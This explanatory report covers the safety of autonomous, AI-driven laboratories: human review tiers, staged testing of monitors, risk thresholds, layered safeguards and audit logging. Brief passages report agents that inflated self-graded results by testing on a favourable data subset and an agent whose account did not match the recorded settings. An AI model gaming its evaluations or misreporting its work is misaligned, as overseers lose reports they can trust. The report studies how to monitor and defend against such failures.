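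Speed matters partly because it affects how scientists think. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, says in Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* that people who wait three months for an answer lose interest, while those who get one quickly ask different questions. Jason Kelly, the head of Ginkgo Bioworks, described the appeal of starting an experiment in the evening and having the data by morning. A review queue that opens at nine would remove much of that advantage. Caution can also limit funding. According to Canty and colleagues, laboratories reduce risk by limiting what their systems do, so few demonstrations are relevant enough to industry to attract the money for better ones.

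Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory software company LabOS, told the trade publication GEN that the self-driving laboratory is a bad idea. Cong wants scientists to set the goals, constraints and acceptable risks, and recommends telling an AI system that "any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval". *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) calls full autonomy an unacceptable operational risk for national facilities with many users, where failures are expensive and every user's experiment is different. It considers full autonomy more acceptable in chemistry laboratories that own their equipment. Helleckes, Putz and colleagues expect a hybrid with sustained human oversight to be the most practical near-term arrangement for bioprocessing (*Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*).

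Some also doubt that speed matters so much. Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, which builds AI for scientific research, told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are "not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited". People will have to step in anyway while the machines are unreliable. *Accelerating Discovery in Natural Science Laboratories with AI and Robotics* (2025), a workshop report, calculates that a workflow of 20 operations, each with a 99 percent success rate, fails about once in five runs. Keeping people involved may mean giving up some benefits of full automation, such as large amounts of data free of human variation, the report says, but it makes the laboratory simpler, less risky and easier to start.

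The best available measurement of the time lost comes from Xu and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame. Their agent used a robot arm to pour, heat and measure liquids, and asked an operator for help when needed. Over 18 runs, waiting for the operator and receiving help took about 12 percent of the total time. The share ranged from nothing in seven runs to a third in one that needed cables moved. Only three of the 42 requests were for permission. In one run, the only request was for permission, and it took 3 minutes 20 seconds out of about 32 minutes. The operator was there throughout and none of the tasks was especially dangerous, so a hazardous synthesis at night could lose far more time.

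Cong would let AI systems handle routine execution freely, while Liu and colleagues want a person to approve the limits first. These positions differ less than they seem to, since neither requires a person to approve every harmless run. The benefits that Ceder and Kelly describe also don't depend on running dangerous reactions unattended overnight.

The time mandatory review takes depends mainly on how much of the work is dangerous. If 5 percent of the 200 daily proposals are in tier C, reviewing them all takes 100 minutes a day, and the machines can do tier A and B work overnight. If 30 percent are in tier C, the reviews take ten hours, more than one person's shift. The laboratory then has to hire another reviewer, use smaller quantities so that some of the work moves to a lower tier, or accept fewer experiments.

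## Testing the thresholds before use and keeping them valid

A laboratory is only assuming that its monitor catches 90 percent of dangerous runs and its reviewer catches 80 percent until it has measured both rates. Since the laboratory can't start dangerous reactions to count how many get through, it can test the software where mistakes are harmless and then give the software control of real reactions in stages.

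### Commissioning in five stages

The laboratory should write down each pass condition before the stage begins, so that nobody can relax it after seeing the results.

| Stage | What happens | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay | The software judges archived experiments in their original order, without access to the results | It stops every past accident and near miss, and its error rate meets the target in each reagent class |
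| 2. Simulation | Testers add faults, such as a stuck valve, a dead sensor or a late message | Every fault ends in the safe state before its deadline |
| 3. Harmless substitutes | The real machines handle coloured water, and an electric heater imitates the heat of reaction | Every stop works, including the emergency stop and the response to a power cut |
| 4. Shadow operation | The software decides, but people decide separately and run the laboratory | The software would have stopped every run that people judged dangerous, and reviewers could keep up with its flags |
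| 5. Limited release | Tier A starts first, then tier B. Tier C runs still need a person's approval | Each tier completes enough clean runs. An incident sends it back to stage 4 |

The replays of the Toronto campaign show how the first stage can work. Liu and colleagues ran the agent and the software checks unchanged with a simulator that returned a well's archived data only after the agent had chosen that well. These replays tested the choice of measurements, but a laboratory could replay safety decisions in the same way.

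An archive contains only experiments that somebody was willing to run. If the chemists have always turned down concentrated nitrations, a replay can show that the software would approve one, but not what would have happened if it had been run.

Simulation can cover some of these cases. *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop*, a report by Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues (2024), recommends testing on digital twins, which are software copies of the equipment, but warns that they take a lot of computing power and are hard to keep matched to the real machines. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a simpler emulator for a coating machine, on which an agent can rehearse the whole recipe-writing process without using the hardware.

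Tests on cheap hardware reveal mistakes that a simulator misses. On their cardboard testbed, Wattoo and colleagues found that a robot arm could smash a vial into the platform without triggering an alarm. Their command checker, RABIT, had calculated the position of the arm but not of the vial in its gripper.

In stage 3, a heater can stand in for the reaction. When a pump adds 1 percent of the reagent per minute to a litre of mixture, the example reaction gives off about 50 watts at a steady rate, so a 50-watt heater in a litre of water can test whether the cooling keeps up. At the same power, water warms less than half as fast as the solvent, so testing the temperature alarm takes a heater of about 117 watts. The tester switches off the cooling without warning and times how long the software takes to stop the pump. The limit in this example is 14.5 minutes. *The ADePT framework for assessing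 autonomous laboratory robotics* calls for a formal safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, before robots work unattended. It also recommends validating their stop functions.

In shadow operation, people should record their decisions before they see the software's, because they might otherwise follow it. Even then, a month without a missed danger is weak evidence that the monitor is reliable. If there are 200 proposals a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a month contains about six dangerous ones. A monitor that misses 10 percent of dangerous proposals would still have a 53 percent chance of catching all six.

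*Safe-SDL* suggests "hundreds of successful operations" without an incident before a system gets more autonomy. After an incident, the system would automatically lose autonomy until someone had found the cause and checked the fix.

### Reading a threshold from past runs

Replay also provides the data for a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted runs against the share of runs accepted. To draw it, the laboratory ranks its archived runs from lowest to highest predicted risk. It then accepts progressively more runs from the top of the list and counts the failures among them at each step.

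The table shows an invented archive of 1,000 tier A runs, 100 of which lost their sample.

| Share accepted | Highest predicted risk accepted | Samples lost | Error among all accepted runs | Error among the runs just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 6% | 15 of 500 | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| 80% | 15% | 44 of 800 | 5.5% | 9.7% |
| 90% | 25% | 62 of 900 | 6.9% | 18% |
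| 100% | 90% | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 38% |

If the laboratory wants to lose at most 3 percent of the samples it accepts, it can accept half the runs, which puts the threshold at a predicted risk of 6 percent.

The cost formulas should use the last column instead. In tier A, a review was worth its cost when a run's own risk was above 23 percent. The runs between 80 and 90 percent coverage have an error rate of 18 percent, so they can go ahead. The final tenth have an error rate of 38 percent and should go to a person. The threshold is therefore about 25 percent. Someone who compared the overall error of 10 percent with the 23 percent threshold would wrongly conclude that no run needed a review.

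If the curve stays flat at 10 percent, the predicted risk doesn't help identify which runs will fail. The curve can also slope the wrong way. In the household game where Llama's confidence tended to be higher in failed runs, accepting only the most confident runs would have raised the error rate.

The points on the curve are also uncertain. With 15 losses in 500 runs, the true rate could plausibly be almost 5 percent. A threshold chosen because it looks good on one set of runs will usually look worse on another, so the laboratory should choose it on older runs and check it on newer ones.

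For tier C, the archive will probably contain no accidents, so the curve will be zero everywhere. The laboratory can plot an earlier warning sign instead, such as the temperature passing its alarm limit.

### Hazards that exist only on paper

Testers can check the monitor as well as the reviewer by planting proposals whose right answers they already know. A dangerous proposal, such as a nitration with the cooling switched off, goes through the normal software, but the reagents stay in the store and a separate program blocks the proposal from reaching the machines. Testers should try that block with a harmless proposal first, and keep all planted proposals out of the optimiser's data.

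People who did not build the monitor should write the test cases. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also suggest using adversarial AI to search for dangerous conditions and ways the system could fail. The agent under test should not grade itself. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which agents that could score their own work inflated their results, for example by testing on a favourable subset of the data.

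To measure the two miss rates separately, the laboratory has to show every planted case to the reviewer, including those that the monitor did not flag. For a fair test, the reviewer should not see the monitor's verdict. Suppose 100 dangerous cases give these results:

| | Reviewer catches it | Reviewer misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags it | 76 | 14 |
| Monitor misses it | 4 | 6 |

The monitor misses 10 percent and the reviewer misses 20 percent. If the reviewer had seen only the flagged cases, their measured miss rate would have been 16 percent, because the flagged cases exclude the hardest ones.

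The number of hazards that get through depends on how the laboratory combines the monitor and the reviewer. If the reviewer sees only flagged runs, 24 of the 100 hazards get through, because the monitor misses 10 and the reviewer wrongly approves 14. If the reviewer sees every run and either of them can block it, six get through, compared with two if their errors were independent.

Safe test cases matter as much as dangerous ones, because a monitor that flags everything would catch all 100 dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues propose reporting four measures: how often a run breaks a safety limit, how many hazardous actions the system intercepts, how many normal actions it wrongly stops, and how long it takes to reach a safe state after a failure. They add that a period without accidents is little evidence of safety unless the system faced real challenges during it.

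### The rule of three

Suppose the monitor catches every planted case. Its miss rate could still be above zero. If it misses a fraction p of all hazards, the probability of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

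p ≈ 3/n

This approximation, the rule of three, is rough for small samples. For ten clean trials it gives a bound of 30 percent, while the exact bound is 26 percent.

| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Clean trials needed | Time at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses less than 1% of hazards | About 300 | 1.5 days |
| Tier B runs cause damage less often than the review threshold of 0.19% | About 1,600 | 8 days |
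| Tier C runs cause accidents less often than the review threshold of 0.0000075 | About 400,000 | 2,000 days |

The software can judge 300 paper cases quickly, but a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each needs 50 hours. Mixing two a day into the reviewer's normal work would spread the review over five months.

*Safe-SDL*'s hundreds of operations are therefore more than enough for tier A, too few for tier B and far too few for tier C. The tier C test would take nearly five and a half years even if all 200 daily runs were in tier C. One accident during the test would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the laboratory would need more than 630,000 runs in total. The laboratory would also have to keep the same models, instruments and kinds of reaction throughout, because the result applies only to the system tested.

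The trials have to be independent too. Three hundred versions of one nitration with slightly different volumes are closer to one trial than to 300. Even a varied set gives the miss rate only for the kinds of hazard its writers thought of.

### Separate layers instead of 400,000 runs

An accident usually requires several things to fail at once, and a laboratory can test each of them separately. In the pump example, suppose the cooling fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, the software then fails to stop the pump in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, and a separate hardware cut-off also fails in fewer than 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, all three happen together in fewer than 1 in 10 million runs, well below the tier C threshold.

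By the rule of three, confirming the first figure requires 3,000 clean runs, and confirming each of the others requires 300 deliberate tests with harmless liquids. Each bound has 95 percent confidence, so all three are true at once with at least 85 percent confidence.

The multiplication is invalid if the layers share a part. If the software and the cut-off read the same temperature probe, and the probe causes all their failures, they fail together. The limit on the accident rate is then 1 in 100,000, which is above the threshold. The cut-off should therefore have its own probe and power supply. The calculation covers only this route to an accident, so other routes, such as the wrong bottle or a gas leak, need separate calculations.

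### Near misses and incident records

Near misses can supply some of these frequencies. A cooling failure that the software handled correctly hurts nobody, but it still counts towards the rate of cooling failures. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* argues that serious incidents in biology laboratories often follow a series of common mistakes, which near-miss reports can reveal earlier. The paper proposes a national reporting system modelled on the US aviation authority's database, but notes that many institutions are reluctant to share.

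Autonomous laboratories can also have near misses without anyone noticing. Veeramani and colleagues point out that a robot may drop a vial or reach for a missing one without detecting the mistake. *AEGIS* describes failed runs that produce no error message, only bad data that the optimiser then learns from. A month with no reported near misses may therefore mean the laboratory lacks the sensors to detect them.

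There is very little public information about accidents in autonomous laboratories. *Safe-SDL* lists four kinds of incident: reactions that overwhelmed the cooling under conditions an AI had recommended, robot collisions, mix-ups that combined incompatible reagents, and lapses in biological containment. It gives no dates, places or counts. The paper describes one case in more detail, in which a synthesis produced a by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer could not distinguish them, so the system continued and produced a complex mixture. This was mainly a scientific failure, and the remedy was to add a second kind of measurement.

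*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) dates the first published example of a self-driving laboratory that optimised chemical reactions to 1988. Yet when Wattoo and colleagues tested RABIT in 2024, they found no earlier safety work or quantitative data to compare it with. There still appears to be no public register of accidents in these laboratories. Large collections of real robot failures for training failure detectors are also scarce, which is partly why Wang and colleagues simulated the failures in *LabRobFail*.

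Ordinary laboratories have somewhat better records. *A Methodology for Dynamic Assessment of Laboratory Safety by SEM-SD* reports more than 260 accidents in US chemical laboratories since 2001, most of them with casualties, but notes that no authoritative database exists. Calculating an accident rate would also require the number of experiments. A safety page from APLU, an association of American public universities, reproduces a 2014 National Research Council recommendation for an anonymous central system covering incidents and near misses in academic laboratories. *Cases of near misses in chemical laboratories of universities and their countermeasures* (Akitsu and Nakane, 2024) describes individual cases, along with comments from graduate students.

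Shared records could shorten the tier C test. Twenty laboratories each making 200 tier C runs a day would reach 400,000 runs in 100 days. But the total would be weak evidence about any one laboratory unless they all had similar equipment, limits and reactions and counted the same things. The ADePT framework recommends that every study report the error rate of each step, how it failed and whether the system recovered.

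### What to record

Investigators can learn from a stop or a missed stop only if they can reconstruct it. A log of only alarms and refusals leaves out missed stops, because the software let those runs through. The laboratory therefore needs to keep the same record for every run.

| Question for the investigators | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| What readings were available? | Values with units, time of measurement, calibration, and a mark on anything missing or out of date |
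| Which rules applied? | The tier, limits, thresholds and model version at that moment |
| Why did the run continue or stop? | The estimated risk, the decision, the reason for it and any human override |
| What did the equipment do? | The command, the device's reply and separate evidence that the action happened |
| Who was involved? | Each request and answer, with times, and every change to a limit |

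Much of this follows Zhang and colleagues, who also distinguish between a command that a device has accepted and one that it has completed. A pump may still be running after the log shows that it accepted a stop command, so a flow reading of zero is better evidence that it stopped. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu and colleagues propose testing whether a reader can follow one sample through every operation and tell whether each command was acknowledged, physically verified or left unresolved. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* describes a system that adds video and records the modelled state of the laboratory before, during and after each block of commands.

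A log can show events in the wrong order if the devices' clocks disagree. For example, if the pump's clock is three minutes slow, its record can show the pump stopping before the alarm when it really stopped after. The order in which messages arrive isn't a reliable guide either, because some take longer than others. Zhang and colleagues therefore record the device's time, a common system time, and the difference between the two clocks.

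People should write down their reasons when they make a decision. Luthra and colleagues cite a study of microscope records which found that the reasons for decisions could not be fully recovered afterwards. Their own system kept every message between a scientist and a team of AI agents during more than 50 hours of X-ray experiments. Between 59 and 68 percent of error corrections involved more than one participant, so a log of only the agent that sent the final command would have missed what the others contributed.

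The agent should not keep its own log. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant in which separate software records each action, the model in use and a digital fingerprint of every file the action read or changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that somebody with high-level access could still alter their current database. A protected log would also have to cover edits made outside the approval process, such as the change to the Toronto injection limit.

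Somebody also has to read the log, because a mismatch between an agent's account and the recorded settings goes unnoticed until an auditor compares them (*Autonomous Research Agents*, 2026). A laboratory could check a few randomly chosen runs each week, including some that raised no alarm.

### When to test again

A change in the laboratory can make old test results invalid, but it rarely requires all five stages again.

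| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New reagent class | Replay with similar classes held out, planted hazards of the new kind, and very small first runs |
| Larger quantity | The tier rating and the cooling test with a heater |
| New instrument or robot | Simulation and harmless substitutes |
| New model version | Replay, all planted cases and a short period of shadow operation |
| Sensor drift | Calibration, then a fresh look at every run since the last good check |

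New reagents matter because prediction intervals can lose much of their coverage on unfamiliar chemistry. A new robot can respond differently to the same commands. When Wattoo and colleagues sent two arms to positions they could not reach, one stopped with an error, while the other silently skipped the move and continued. If the skipped move was meant to take the arm around an object, the next move could make the arm hit it.

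A drifting sensor is harder to notice. In the sealed-reactor example, the model gave a 0.4 percent chance of exceeding the pressure limit. If the gauge has drifted and now reads 1 bar low, and the model has learned from those readings, the true chance is 2.3 percent. The predictions and the readings still agree, so only a check against a second gauge would reveal the problem.

Other changes show up as a growing gap between predictions and measurements. *Safe-SDL* proposes restricting operations when this happens, until someone finds out whether the model or a sensor is at fault. For example, a laboratory could check measurements in batches of 20. If the model's 90 percent intervals are accurate, about two measurements per batch should fall outside them, and the laboratory could retest if seven or more do. At 200 runs a day, chance alone would trigger a retest about once every six weeks.
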